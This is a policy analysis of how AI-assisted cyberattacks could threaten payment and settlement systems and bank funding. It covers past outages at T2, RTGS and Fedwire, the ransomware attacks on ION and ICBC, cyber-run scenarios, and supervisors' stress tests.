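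Payment systems use cryptographic signatures to check which bank sent an instruction, so an attacker who could forge them could send false orders in any bank's name. A large enough quantum computer could forge the most widely used kinds of signature, although nobody is known to have built one. In August 2024 the American standards agency NIST published three standards meant to withstand such a machine, and it encourages organisations to start moving to them. Two of the three are for signatures and rest on different mathematics, so a weakness in one need not affect the other. If anyone became able to forge a payment system's signatures, every participant would have to change its method of signing, which is a bigger job than patching a single program, and the central system would have to accept both methods until the last participant had switched. The change takes years, so payment systems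 have to start it well before anyone can forge a signature.

### A head start for defenders

AI companies have tried to give defenders time by letting them use the strongest models first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. The first members included JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Google. According to Crisanto and colleagues, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, including Swift.

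In February, OpenAI started a scheme that gives verified security specialists fewer restrictions, and it later set up a programme called Daybreak. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find software flaws and develop repairs, which OpenAI has offered through Daybreak since 5 November.

Swift is a sensible choice for early access because more than 11,000 institutions send payment instructions through it, so one repair there protects all of them. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's public figures leave out what Swift and other members find in their own systems. Some members have published results, including the internet company Cloudflare, which reportedly found about 2,000 faults, 400 of them serious. Companies can repair their own software without waiting for a volunteer, so the programme has probably done more good than the open-source figures show, but outsiders cannot check how much.

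Access can also end without warning. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to withdraw them from all foreign nationals. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying, though Crisanto and colleagues describe the cut-off as applying to users who were not US citizens. The government later let about 100 American organisations, including banks, use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the order on 1 July.

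Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks, but the ESRB described Project Glasswing as "effectively halted" in that period. European banks were already waiting for access, because the first rounds went mainly to American institutions and later ones still left out some EU countries. A bank that relies on a frontier model to find flaws in its systems depends on another shared supplier, and a foreign government can cut off its access to that supplier.

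### How long the head start lasts

The head start lasts until attackers can download a model as good as the defenders' own. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In November the research group Epoch AI, using its own measure, put the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

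Defenders' head start with the models of spring 2026 ended in November, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro for download. AISI found it about as capable as Mythos 5 in three new simulated attacks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By then, defenders had had Mythos 5 for about five months and Mythos Preview for about seven. In those seven months, open-source maintainers fixed one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

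An attacker with Kimi K3.1 Pro would not necessarily find the other seven eighths, because different models find different flaws and searching takes money and skill. But defenders can no longer assume that only they can search for these flaws. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest and better defended simulated network in every completed run. If the lag stays the same, defenders have until about the middle of 2027 before people can download models that strong.

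### What supervisors ask of banks

Financial authorities have mostly asked banks to do what existing rules require, but faster. In a joint statement on 15 May 2026, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury said British firms should be able to assess and repair flaws quickly and in large numbers, with automation where necessary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI* reports that this includes flaws in suppliers' products and in open-source software. A British industry group expects the time allowed for repairs to fall from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours.

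The ECB gave the large banks it supervises until 31 October to submit an action plan that names the people responsible and sets out resources and deadlines, the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow reported. It will compare the plans and tell the banks where they fall short. It postponed its yearly questionnaire on technology risk by five months to make room for this work. Germany's supervisor has set up a division for short, targeted technology inspections. In the United States, an executive order created a clearing house to coordinate finding and fixing flaws in critical infrastructure, including banks.

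These requests are reasonable but partly conflict with supervisors' older requirements that banks test and document changes and keep their services running. The ESRB acknowledges that such rules can slow repairs. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, wants supervisors to accept more planned downtime as a sign of good security practice. Banks have an interest in leniency about outages, but the proposal makes sense because others can plan around two hours of announced maintenance on a Sunday, while an intruder could cause an outage without warning.

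Supervising banks one by one cannot fix flaws in the software they share. If a thousand banks are waiting for a patch from the same supplier, supervisors can't speed it up by writing to each bank. The clearing house and Project Glasswing address that problem more directly, though neither can force an unpaid maintainer to work faster. The ESRB concludes that there is not yet a fully effective way to deal with the risk.

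### Who gains in the long run

The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to gain more in the long run, as it says they did from earlier changes in technology. Good arguments support the long-run forecast. A given version of a program contains a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one for everybody who installs it. Developers can also search their code before release, when no attacker has seen it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and attackers can no longer use that flaw against updated machines.

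The web browser Firefox is the most encouraging example. After the announcement of Mythos Preview, the browser's developers repaired six times as many security flaws per month as before, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. It is too early to tell whether the supply of flaws is running out, but a fall in new findings while the models keep improving would be strong evidence that it is.

"Black October" was a wave of critical flaws that researchers disclosed in autumn 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees the strain on the people responding to these flaws partly as a sign that the system is working. Lambert also expects the number of new flaws to take a long time to level off.

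The main argument against the optimistic view is that defenders benefit only from repairs they install. Firefox had more than 100 developers working on its flaws and updates itself on most users' computers. Banks, by contrast, run many old systems that their makers no longer support or that few people still understand. They depend on suppliers that may be slow, and they cannot restart a payment system whenever a patch arrives. New software also brings new flaws, and developers who use AI to write much more code may add flaws as fast as they remove them.

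Much of the cost of security is the same whatever a bank's size, which puts smaller banks in a weaker position, and the ESRB worries that they will fall further behind. Many of them buy their systems from a specialised supplier, which can afford better security than any one of them and can install a patch for all its clients in one night. This makes each bank safer but exposes more of them to the same failure, as happened with C-Edge.

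Defenders will probably gain the advantage first in software that has many paid developers and updates itself, and last in the old, specialised systems behind payments. Even if the ESRB is right about the long run, banks face several years in which attackers have strong models and much of the repair work remains unfinished.

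## When a settlement system stops or its records cannot be trusted

There is no public report of an attacker shutting down the main settlement system of a large economy. But three such systems have stopped since 2021, because of a failed storage device in the euro area, a software bug in the UK and a mistimed maintenance job in the United States. The longest outage lasted about ten hours, and all three systems were running again by the end of the day. In the euro area and the UK, the operators spent part of the outage working out whether they could trust their data, which could be much harder if an intruder had altered the records.

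### The euro area, February 2025

On 27 February 2025, a component of T2's storage system and the mechanism that should have taken over from it failed at the same time. According to the ECB, the manufacturer knew of no earlier case. The fault also stopped T2S, the euro area's shared platform for securities trades, and partly disrupted instant payments for an hour.

Both systems slowed down from 8:07 a.m. and were unavailable from 10:15 a.m., according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA. The ECB closed T2S's communication channels from 10:06 a.m. to 6:20 p.m., according to The TRADE's *European trade settlement outage resolved after incident reverberates through market on Thursday*. That matches the ECB's figure of about eight hours for T2S. Its figure of about ten hours for T2 appears to include the slowdown, since services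 resumed after 6 p.m. T2 has usually settled only about 15 per cent of a day's value by 8 a.m., so probably more than half of an ordinary day's €1.9 trillion had to wait.

The ECB told banks to keep adding payments to the queue and left an emergency channel open for "very critical payments", according to Metrobank Wealth Insights' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system*. T2S was also down, so banks that needed to borrow had trouble moving the securities they pledge to the central bank as collateral.

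Salaries and welfare payments reached thousands of people late, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (2026). Many securities trades also missed their settlement date. A party that fails to deliver normally pays a penalty, but national regulators did not expect depositories to charge penalties for 27 and 28 February, because the participants had not caused the failures (A&O Shearman, *ESMA statement on treatment of settlement fails*, 2025).

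To finish the day, the operator moved the deadline for exchanging securities for cash from 4 p.m. to 10 p.m., according to Clearstream's client notice *T2S* (2025). Both systems closed by midnight, and very few payments failed altogether. Because of this incident, T2's daily average of rejected payments was higher that February than in any other month of the year, at 74. Even if all the month's rejections had fallen on the 27th, they would have totalled about 1,500, or a third of 1 per cent of an average day's payments. A few large payments that went wrong at participants in August left more value unsettled than the February outage did.

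An ECB official told Reuters that the failed hardware had several backups and that the bank was still analysing why they had not taken over, according to TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). Markus Ferber, a member of the European Parliament committee that oversees the ECB, called the hardware failure excusable but the lack of an instant backup inexcusable.

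A second site was available, but the ECB delayed switching to it because it first suspected a database fault and wanted to check, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). That was sensible, because any damage to the database might also have affected the second site. The fault turned out to be in the hardware, but doubts about the database had added to the delay.

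The ECB drew up 20 improvements and had made most of them by the end of 2025. T2 has since had two short outages, on 29 June and 6 July 2026. The same software update caused both, and the second lasted about 40 minutes.

### The UK, August 2023

Eighteen months before the euro outage, the Bank of England had an actual case of database corruption. Early on 14 August 2023, its staff found that the software linking its RTGS system to Swift could not connect. The Bank's *Real-Time Gross Settlement (RTGS) system and CHAPS Annual Report 2022/23* (2023) traces the problem to a bug in a supplier's software that only one other of the supplier's financial clients had ever triggered.

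The corruption was present at both the Bank's sites. Staff restored the database from a backup, found it was still corrupted, and went back to an earlier backup, which worked. They finished at about 11:40 a.m., and CHAPS, the UK's system for large payments, began settling at 12:20 p.m. instead of 6 a.m.

CHAPS cleared the backlog by mid-afternoon and closed at about 7 p.m., an hour later than usual. It settled 188,895 payments worth about £336 billion in a little over half its usual hours. RTÉ gives the normal daily total as about £350 billion. RTÉ warned at the time that some people might be unable to complete house purchases on schedule, but every payment that banks submitted settled that day.

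The delay could have spread through two other systems. CLS settles foreign exchange trades by exchanging both currencies together, so late sterling payments can hold up other currencies. Early that morning, the Bank, CLS and its members made the sterling payments using a workaround they had already prepared. CREST, which settles British securities trades, normally draws on money in RTGS. That day it used money generated within CREST, and staff restored its link to RTGS in the late afternoon.

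It also helped that CHAPS had not yet opened, because staff could restore an older backup without erasing any of that day's CHAPS payments. If they had found the same corruption at three in the afternoon, an older backup might have lacked tens of thousands of final payments. The Bank did not report any false balances.

### The United States, February 2021

On 24 February 2021, an automated maintenance process at a Federal Reserve data centre started during business hours instead of after them. It disrupted all 14 of the Fed's payment services, including Fedwire and ACH, which carries wages, bills and other ordinary payments in batches. A spokeswoman attributed the incident to human error (Banking Dive, 2021).

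Staff noticed the problem at about 11:15 a.m. The Associated Press (2021) reported that Fedwire was down from about 12:40 to 3:15 p.m., and Independent Banker's *Fed payment services back up following disruption* (2021) reported that the main services were all running again by 3:25 p.m. The Federal Reserve puts Fedwire's average value that year at $4.0 trillion a day, but there is no reliable figure for how much of it the outage delayed. Dwolla (2021), a payment company, warned customers that the outage had also affected retail payments made by standard and same-day ACH transfer.

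When the services came back, the Fed told banks to wait several minutes for the backlog to clear, then work out which of their payments had gone through before sending more. S&P Global quoted the message, which called this step "critical". Banks had to do this even though the outage had lasted only a few hours and nobody suspected that the records were wrong.

### Why the harm stayed small

Payments could wait in the queue and settle once the central system was running again, as in the simulations with Finnish data. This is harder if the outage lasts past the end of the day. The Bank of England notes that a payment not made by then can change what banks hold and owe overnight, and may cause more problems the next morning.

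All three operators restored service before midnight, partly because nobody was trying to stop them. The outages are good evidence that a large economy can cope without settlement for most of a day, but they are little help in predicting what would happen if it had to go a week.

### Attacks on ION and ICBC

Attackers have stopped firms elsewhere in the settlement chain. On 31 January 2023, ransomware hit a division of the software company ION. Brokers used its software to process derivatives trades already made on exchanges. ION disconnected the affected servers, and 42 clients lost the service. Their staff had to match trades and work out positions by hand, often in spreadsheets.

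The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, held back its weekly report on traders' positions for about three weeks because some brokers had not sent it accurate data. But trading continued. The exchanges and clearing houses were still running, and brokers could check their spreadsheets against those institutions' own reliable records of the trades. As far as anyone has reported, no broker needed emergency funds.

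The attack on ICBC Financial Services, in contrast, created an urgent need for money. This New York firm, owned by the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, cleared trades in US government bonds for other firms. When ransomware hit on 8 November 2023, the firm disconnected its systems. Bloomberg reported that a messenger carried the firm's settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The firm announced that it had cleared the bond trades made on the day of the attack and the next day's repo trades, which are short-term loans secured on bonds.

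The disruption left it temporarily owing $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that settled its trades, according to Reuters. The debt, in effect a loan from BNY, was many times the broker's own capital, and its parent in China supplied the money to repay it. If the parent had not paid, BNY might have had to sell bonds to recover its money, or take a loss.

The government bond market kept working because the firm handled only a small part of it and its clients could clear their trades elsewhere. BNY's systems and the Federal Reserve's were also intact. In both attacks, the victims could rebuild what they had lost from other institutions' records. Banks normally use a central settlement system's records to resolve disagreements about their balances, so errors in those records are harder to correct.

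### When the backup has the same error

A settlement system usually copies each change to a second site almost immediately, so it loses few or no payments if the first site fails. This also copies errors, so a second site protects against a fire much better than against a false entry. Older backups may not contain the error, but they lack every payment made after they were created.

The longer a false entry goes unnoticed, the more payments staff would have to check. In its main settlement window, T2 handles roughly 28,000 payments worth €120 billion an hour. If staff found a false entry after four hours, they would have about 110,000 payments worth more than €480 billion to check. If they found it after a week, they would have more than 2 million payments worth €9.7 trillion.

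### One false balance and three payments

Suppose bank A has 20 in its account at the central bank, banks B, C and D have 10 each, and an intruder adds 40 to A's recorded balance. A pays 50 to B, which its real balance of 20 would not have covered. B uses the money to pay 45 to C, and C pays 40 to D. The central bank's staff then discover the false entry and remove the 40 from A's account.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
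|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True opening balances | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| After the false entry | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| A pays B 50 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| B pays C 45 | 10 | 15 | 55 | 10 | 90 |
| C pays D 40 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 50 | 90 |
| After removing the false 40 | −30 | 15 | 15 | 50 | 50 |

A false entry of 40 has led to payments of 135. B, C and D did nothing wrong, and each had good reason to think the money it received was real.

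The central bank could restore the opening balances, but that would undo three payments it had declared final. If A, B and C sent the payments again, all three would wait in the queue, because A cannot pay 50 from a balance of 20, B cannot pay 45 from 10 and C cannot pay 40 from 10. B and C would still regard their debts as paid.

It would probably be better to let the payments stand and treat A's negative balance as a loan of 30. If A is healthy, it can borrow the money elsewhere and repay the central bank. If A fails, the central bank may lose up to 30, but the other banks keep their money.

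This solution works only if the central bank knows which balance was false. Until it does, D's 50 looks the same as any other 50, and any payment D makes from it could pass the problem to another bank. The operator may have to stop the whole system while it investigates, so corrupted records can also cause an outage.

A falsely low balance does a different kind of harm, because it can hold up genuine payments. If the intruder had taken 15 from A's account instead, a payment of 10 would have sat in the queue, and the bank waiting for it might have suspected that A was in trouble.

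### What has to match before reopening

The operator has to find the last moment when the balances were right and work forward from there. In the example, the opening balances and the three payments should leave A with −30, B with 15, C with 15 and D with 50. The system shows 10, 15, 15 and 50, so A's balance is 40 too high.

Adding up all the balances is a quick first check. Here the total is 90, which is 40 more than the central bank's own accounts should show. But if the intruder had moved the 40 from D's account instead of inventing it, the total would still be right, so the operator has to check each account separately.

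It also needs a correct list of payments, which it can compare with the banks' own records. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Fedwire Funds Service Business Continuity Guide* describes how this works after an ordinary disruption. Each message has a sequence number, so if messages 101, 102 and 104 arrived, the Fed can tell the bank that 103 is missing. According to separate guidance from the Federal Reserve Banks, the missing messages are usually the last ones before the disruption, but earlier ones may be missing too.

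Banks can create new errors while fixing old ones. If B did not know whether its 45 had reached C and sent it again, C could end up with 45 too much. The Fed therefore advises banks not to resend a payment by another route if they are unsure whether the first one went through. In *Best Practices for Mitigating Systemic Risk*, the Payments Risk Committee, a private-sector group sponsored by the New York Fed, advises banks to decide in advance how they will identify and handle unconfirmed payments.

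The cash records must also agree with those of other systems. If C paid the 40 for a bond, a securities depository has already moved the bond from D to C. Cancelling the payment without returning the bond would leave C with both the bond and the money. At the end of 2025, 69 other infrastructures settled through T2, so its operator might have to check its records against those of dozens of institutions before reopening.

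All this takes time, but reopening too early could be worse. The Bank of England says it must restore the integrity of its data before it resumes settlement, because so much money passes through the system.

### How long a false balance could last

A large false balance at a central bank would probably not stay hidden for long, because the bank that owns the account keeps its own record of it. Bank A's treasurer expects a balance of 20 and has good reason to question 60. T2 has 951 direct participants, and each keeps a record of what it has sent and received. An intruder inside T2 cannot change those records without also breaking into the banks.

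Small errors spread over many accounts could take longer to find, especially if each looked like a late payment or a wrong fee. An error at a bank could also take longer to find if the bank's own records were false too. In India, attackers altered or deleted records at some of the firms they robbed, so a firm's own copy is not always reliable.

### With the intruder still inside

Neither the outages nor the attacks on ION and ICBC combined a stopped central system, false balances and an intruder who was still active. The faults that caused the outages were accidental and did not recur during repairs, and the attacks left the central records intact. An intruder who still had access could alter the records again after staff restored them, so the operator would first have to remove the intruder and make sure that the clean backup did not let them back in. In 2025, a suspected database fault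 delayed the switch to a second site, so a suspected attack would probably cause a longer delay.

The staff would also have to repair the system without fully trusting their usual tools. In London, staff could rely on their monitoring, backups and calls with banks. After an intrusion, they would need to check each of these before using it, because the intruder might have interfered with it. The outage would therefore probably last longer than the ten hours the euro area lost, but nobody knows how much longer.

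AI agents could make recovery harder by attacking banks at the same time as the settlement system. Adrian and colleagues expect AI to make simultaneous incidents more likely. The system's operator could rebuild false central records with the banks' help, but it would have fewer reliable copies to compare if several large banks could not trust their own records either. It would then have to keep the system closed for longer or reopen with some balances still in dispute.

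## How an intrusion could turn into a run or a funding squeeze

A customer whose bank fails to make a payment usually cannot tell why. The bank may be insolvent, owing more than its assets are worth, or it may be sound but locked out of its own systems. Even the bank's managers may need days to find out how much damage an intruder has done. Customers who move their money elsewhere are safe in either case, but if enough of them do, a sound bank can run out of cash.

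A cyber run is a rush to withdraw money set off by a cyber incident. *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) examines how one might develop at large American banks, focusing on wholesale depositors, such as companies and investment funds, whose balances are usually far too large for deposit insurance to cover. These customers need their deposits every day to make payments, so being locked out hurts them even if the money is safe.

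In an ordinary run, a bank can reassure depositors by showing that it has plenty of capital, and long-standing customers are slower to leave. Both help less in a cyber run, because customers may move their money without believing that the bank is failing. A treasurer might, for example, move the payroll to another bank for a week.

### Why healthy banks could lose deposits first

A bank that cannot send payments cannot pay out most withdrawals, but it keeps receiving money. Withdrawals would therefore start at banks that still work, as their customers wonder which bank will be next.

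Suppose a company keeps $50 million at bank B and has to pay wages and suppliers on Friday. Moving the money would cost $5,000 in fees and staff time, and missing the payments would cost $1 million. The company should move the money if it thinks B has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being locked out by Friday (5,000 ÷ 1,000,000). In a normal week the chance might be 0.01 per cent, so the company leaves the money at B. If an intruder has just shut down bank A and the treasurer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that B has the same flaw, the company should move the money, even though B may be healthy.

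If other large depositors reason the same way, B may run short of cash, which gives even depositors who aren't worried about hackers a reason to leave. Something similar happened in 2008 to money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and which many institutions use like bank accounts. One fund lost money when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, but most of the money that investors then withdrew came from funds with no significant exposure to Lehman. At the peak, institutions were withdrawing more than 10 per cent a day.

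A run on Bank A itself could begin when it reopens. The bank might have more cash than before the attack, but its customers would have had days to plan their withdrawals.

### Twelve large American banks

Duffie and Younger studied 12 American bank groups, each with at least $250 billion in assets. The ten they name are JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Citibank, State Street, Bank of New York Mellon, U.S. Bank, Toronto Dominion, PNC and Capital One. Together the 12 held more than $2.8 trillion in wholesale deposits.

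Regulators already require such banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress. Duffie and Younger compared the withdrawals that this rule allows for with two cyber runs, and tested whether an average large commercial bank could raise cash fast enough:

| Scenario | Wholesale deposits withdrawn on the first day | Withdrawn within 30 days | Result for the average bank |
|---|---|---|---|
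| Existing liquidity rule | 10% | 24% | Enough cash |
| Adverse cyber run | 20% | 50% | Enough cash |
| Severe cyber run | 30% | 75% | Moderate shortfalls |

Across the 12 banks, liquid assets equalled about 78 per cent of wholesale funding. Reserves at the Federal Reserve, which a bank can use at once, made up 25 percentage points of this, and the rest was mainly government bonds and mortgage securities. The ratio was only about 50 per cent at custody banks, which hold securities for investors.

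Duffie and Younger conclude that the banks could survive even a relatively extreme cyber run, but the margin is thin. A severe run would take 75 per cent of deposits, and the banks' assets cover 78 per cent of them. If all 12 banks suffered the severe run together and none of the money came back to them, about $840 billion would leave on the first day, but they have only roughly $700 billion in reserves. They would have to borrow the difference against their bonds, from the market or the Federal Reserve.

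The Federal Reserve made such a loan in 1985, when it lent $23 billion to the Bank of New York after a software failure left the bank unable to deliver securities it had promised.

Duffie and Younger acknowledge that the withdrawal rates are guesses, because no large bank had suffered a run of this kind. Younger was a managing director at JPMorgan, one of the banks in the sample.

### How the figures have aged

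The 78 per cent figure is based on balance sheets from the third quarter of 2018, so it is not current. Banks gained reserves during the pandemic, but they also gained deposits that could be withdrawn, because a central bank usually adds to deposits when it creates reserves by buying bonds from investors.

The assumed speed looks less extreme than it did in 2019. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank's losses on bonds had given them reason to doubt that it was solvent, and many of them knew each other, so customers of other banks might move more slowly. But the episode shows that a single bank can lose 20 or 30 per cent of its deposits on the first day of a run.

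In a newer test, published in the International Monetary Fund's *Cyber Risk*, Barbosa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used data from September 2023 to calculate how large an outflow would push each of about 80 large banks worldwide below its required level of liquid assets. Losing 25 per cent of wholesale deposits would push about 20 per cent of the banks below that level. The same percentage loss of retail deposits, which belong mainly to households, would push about 60 per cent of them below it.

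Retail deposits probably matter more here because regulators expect few households to withdraw their money. The American rule assumes that only 3 per cent of stable retail deposits will be withdrawn, so banks hold few liquid assets against them. A bank whose liquid assets fall below the required level still has cash, but the banks least able to withstand outflows also tended to have weaker cybersecurity ratings.

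### When lenders stop lending

Banks also borrow from lenders who can pull their funding simply by declining to renew a loan. Some large American banks own securities dealers that each borrow more than $100 billion overnight in the repo market, using bonds as collateral. The dealers have to renew or replace those loans every day.

Good collateral normally reassures lenders, but a fund that needs its cash back the next morning may still avoid a borrower whose systems could freeze overnight. Duffie and Younger do not expect this even in a severe cyber run, but consider it plausible in an extreme one.

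Rescuing a dealer would be harder than rescuing a bank. American law strictly limits how much a bank can lend to a dealer in the same group. It also bars the Federal Reserve from giving emergency funding to an individual dealer, although the Fed can set up a lending programme for several. When ransomware stopped ICBC's New York broker in 2023, its Chinese parent had to supply it with money.

### Money that is safe but hard to spend

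In 2008, much of the withdrawn money went to money market funds that hold government debt. These funds had more than $2.3 trillion in assets in early 2019 and could probably have found enough safe investments for another large inflow. But they have no direct connection to the payment system and cannot borrow from the Federal Reserve during the day.

Almost two thirds of the 12 banks' wholesale deposits were for everyday business such as payroll and settling trades. A company that moved this money to a fund would have to sell fund shares each time it made a payment. If thousands of companies sold shares at once, the funds might be unable to keep up. The banks that lost the deposits would also have fewer reserves for their own payments, so more of them might start hoarding liquidity.

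Duffie and Younger therefore worry more about a slowdown in payments than about the largest banks failing. They propose an emergency payment node, a bank that would stay dormant until a crisis and then process payments for other banks, securities dealers and money market funds. Its only assets would be deposits at the Federal Reserve, so its customers would have little reason to doubt it.

Such a safe bank could make a run worse by giving depositors an ideal place to move their money. To limit this, Duffie and Younger suggest that it pay no interest, limit opening balances and close as soon as the crisis ends. It would also be expensive to keep ready, and each test could expose it to an intruder. In 2025, Eisenbach and colleagues still described the design of such tools as a subject for future research.

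### Deposits after real incidents

Real incidents have had much smaller effects than those in these scenarios. Barbosa and colleagues estimated how deposits at American banks changed after malicious cyber incidents between 2014 and 2022, controlling for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all of them. Deposits fell modestly on average. At smaller banks, defined as the bottom two thirds by deposits, they were about 5 per cent lower roughly six quarters later.

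A bank can usually replace 5 per cent of its deposits over a year and a half. Barbosa and colleagues found that no significant cyber run had yet occurred, which they attributed to the limited effect of past incidents on financial transactions. Their method weights every incident equally, so a leak of a few customers' details counts as much as an outage lasting days. Their finding is good evidence that ordinary incidents don't cause runs, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a long lockout at a major bank.

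The South Korean and Indian attacks of 2026 were also weak tests of whether an intrusion can cause a run. In South Korea the intruders copied data from support systems, and in India most of the known victims were small firms, so most depositors in both countries had little reason to fear losing access to their accounts. Deposit figures from the affected banks would be the best evidence of whether customers moved money anyway.

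The rush to withdraw from Binance in autumn 2026 was closer to a cyber run. But a cryptocurrency exchange has no deposit insurance and no central bank ready to lend to it, so its customers have more reason to withdraw quickly than most bank depositors.

### Losses large enough to justify a run

An intrusion can also cost so much that depositors are right to doubt the bank's solvency. Most incidents cost far less, and firms of all kinds reported a median direct loss of about $0.4 million. Barbosa and colleagues estimated the rare large losses by fitting a distribution for extreme events to losses from 2012 to 2021.

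They estimated that the largest loss at any one financial firm in a country would be about $152 million in a typical year. Once in ten years it would reach $2.2 billion, up from about $300 million in their estimate for 2017. For firms of all kinds, the once-in-ten-years figure was $2.5 billion. The estimates apply to countries with more than ten reported incidents a year, and they depend heavily on a few very large losses.

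These figures describe the worst-hit firm in a whole country, so the chance that a particular bank loses $2.2 billion is much lower than one in ten. A giant bank could cover such a loss from its capital, but a bank with $1 billion in capital would be insolvent, and its uninsured depositors would have good reason to withdraw their money.

Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) repeat the warning in more recent IMF work, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. They list access to deposits among the services that a cyberattack could disrupt, but give no new estimate of withdrawals.

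### An attack in a bad month

The same intrusion would do more harm when markets are already under stress, as Eisenbach and colleagues found for the turmoil of early 2020.

Part of the reason is that daily payments by the five most active banks rose from about four times their reserves to almost six times in March, which left them less able to absorb a disruption. Banks also sent payments later in the day, a common sign that they are worried about running short of funds. In the simulations, hoarding and the attack together stopped nearly three times as many payments by value in March as in other months.

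Higher payment volumes also mattered, but probably less than the fact that the biggest banks' reserves had become harder to manage. Over two decades, a ten-point rise in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, was associated with about $70 billion more in Fedwire payments a day. That is only about 2 per cent of Fedwire's daily payments in 2020.

An attack and a market crisis may also coincide because a war causes both, or because an attacker waits for a crisis in order to do more damage. Reserves that a central bank adds to calm markets also help banks withstand an attack. But emergency loans require collateral, and an outage of several days could leave banks needing to borrow more than their collateral allows.

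In autumn 2026, according to Vamvakidis and Wu, banks holding 22 per cent of global banking assets would have fallen below their capital requirements in the IMF's adverse scenario, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. That scenario is a general financial shock, and a cyberattack during one would hit banks that investors already had reason to doubt.

### Several banks at once

Customers have mostly stayed with their banks after single incidents, but they might behave differently if several banks went down in the same week. In the example of the company with $50 million, a failure at bank A matters only because it makes a failure at bank B seem more likely. B's customers learn almost nothing about B from a mistake by A's own staff, but if three banks that run the same software go down, every customer of a fourth bank that runs it has good reason to move their money.

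Several banks may then have to sell bonds on the same day. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warns of such fire sales, in which forced selling pushes prices down. A bank that sold bonds usually worth $50 billion at a 5 per cent discount would lose $2.5 billion, even if no intruder had entered its systems. That equals the IMF's estimate of a once-in-ten-years cyber loss.

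Several things could limit the panic. If nobody knows which banks are safe, many customers may decide to wait rather than risk moving their money to another affected bank. Insured households have less to lose, and central banks would probably lend freely. Much would depend on how long the outages lasted, because many companies can manage for an afternoon without access to their money but few could miss a payroll.

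Repeated attacks might instead cause deposits to drift slowly from small banks to large ones. Barbosa and colleagues found that firms attacked in the past two years were less likely to be attacked again, apparently because they had improved their defences. But those data end in 2022, and in India in 2026 attackers returned to firms that had only partly fixed their weaknesses. If AI agents make such repeat attacks common, the drift in deposits could weaken small banks and leave more payments dependent on the few large banks whose failure would do the most harm to others.

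False rumours can cause a run without any break-in. In June 2014, false emails and social media posts claimed that First Investment Bank, Bulgaria's largest domestically owned bank, was short of cash, and customers withdrew about 10 per cent of its retail deposits. Another Bulgarian bank was already in trouble, which made the claim easier to believe. A real attack would make such a claim more credible, and a bank whose website and phone lines were down would struggle to deny it. Eisenbach and colleagues think the effect of misinformation during an attack has been studied too little, so there is no good estimate of how much it would add to the damage.

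## What official stress tests and loss scenarios estimate

Supervisors in the UK and the euro area have tested how banks would recover from a cyberattack, but they did not set out to estimate how likely a systemic attack is. The best-known estimate of what a systemic attack would cost, $3.5 trillion, comes from an insurance market and depends on probabilities that past events can hardly confirm. Authorities are now planning tests with AI-led attacks on several firms at once, but the main British test will not take place until 2027.

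### Measuring time instead of capital

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor imagines a deep recession, estimates how much each bank would lose and checks whether its capital could absorb the loss. According to FF News, the Bank of England uses the results to help set banks' capital buffers and planned to publish each bank's 2025 results.

Capital does not help a bank that is locked out of its own systems, so a cyber stress test assumes the attacker has already breached its defences. It assesses how long services would be down, what the bank could do in the meantime, and whether the harm would stay tolerable.

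In March 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks after the stability of the British financial system, decided that the system should be able to make every payment by the end of the day it is due. Whether an outage breaches this limit therefore depends on when it starts as well as how long it lasts. A nine-hour outage that starts at 6 a.m. leaves the rest of the day to process delayed payments, but one that starts at 3 p.m. lasts until midnight. The UK's August 2023 outage stayed within the limit because every payment that banks submitted settled that day.

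### The Bank of England's tests

The Bank's 2022 test covered retail payments, the everyday payments of households and businesses. In the scenario, an attacker with an inside accomplice changed payees' details at two firms at once to redirect payments, and staff discovered this outside business hours. Firms took part voluntarily and worked through the scenario on paper, with no pass or fail result.

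Breeden and Mackinnon (2023), in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*, stress that firms have to decide quickly and together. Stopping payments to contain the damage affects other banks too, so the two officials urged firms to work out in advance what the others are likely to do and who can take decisions at night.

They also wanted firms to practise sending payments by other routes and check how much those routes can carry. If a payment still could not arrive on time, a bank could give customers emergency cash or a larger overdraft. A household may not mind much that its wages are a day late if it can still buy food and pay its rent.

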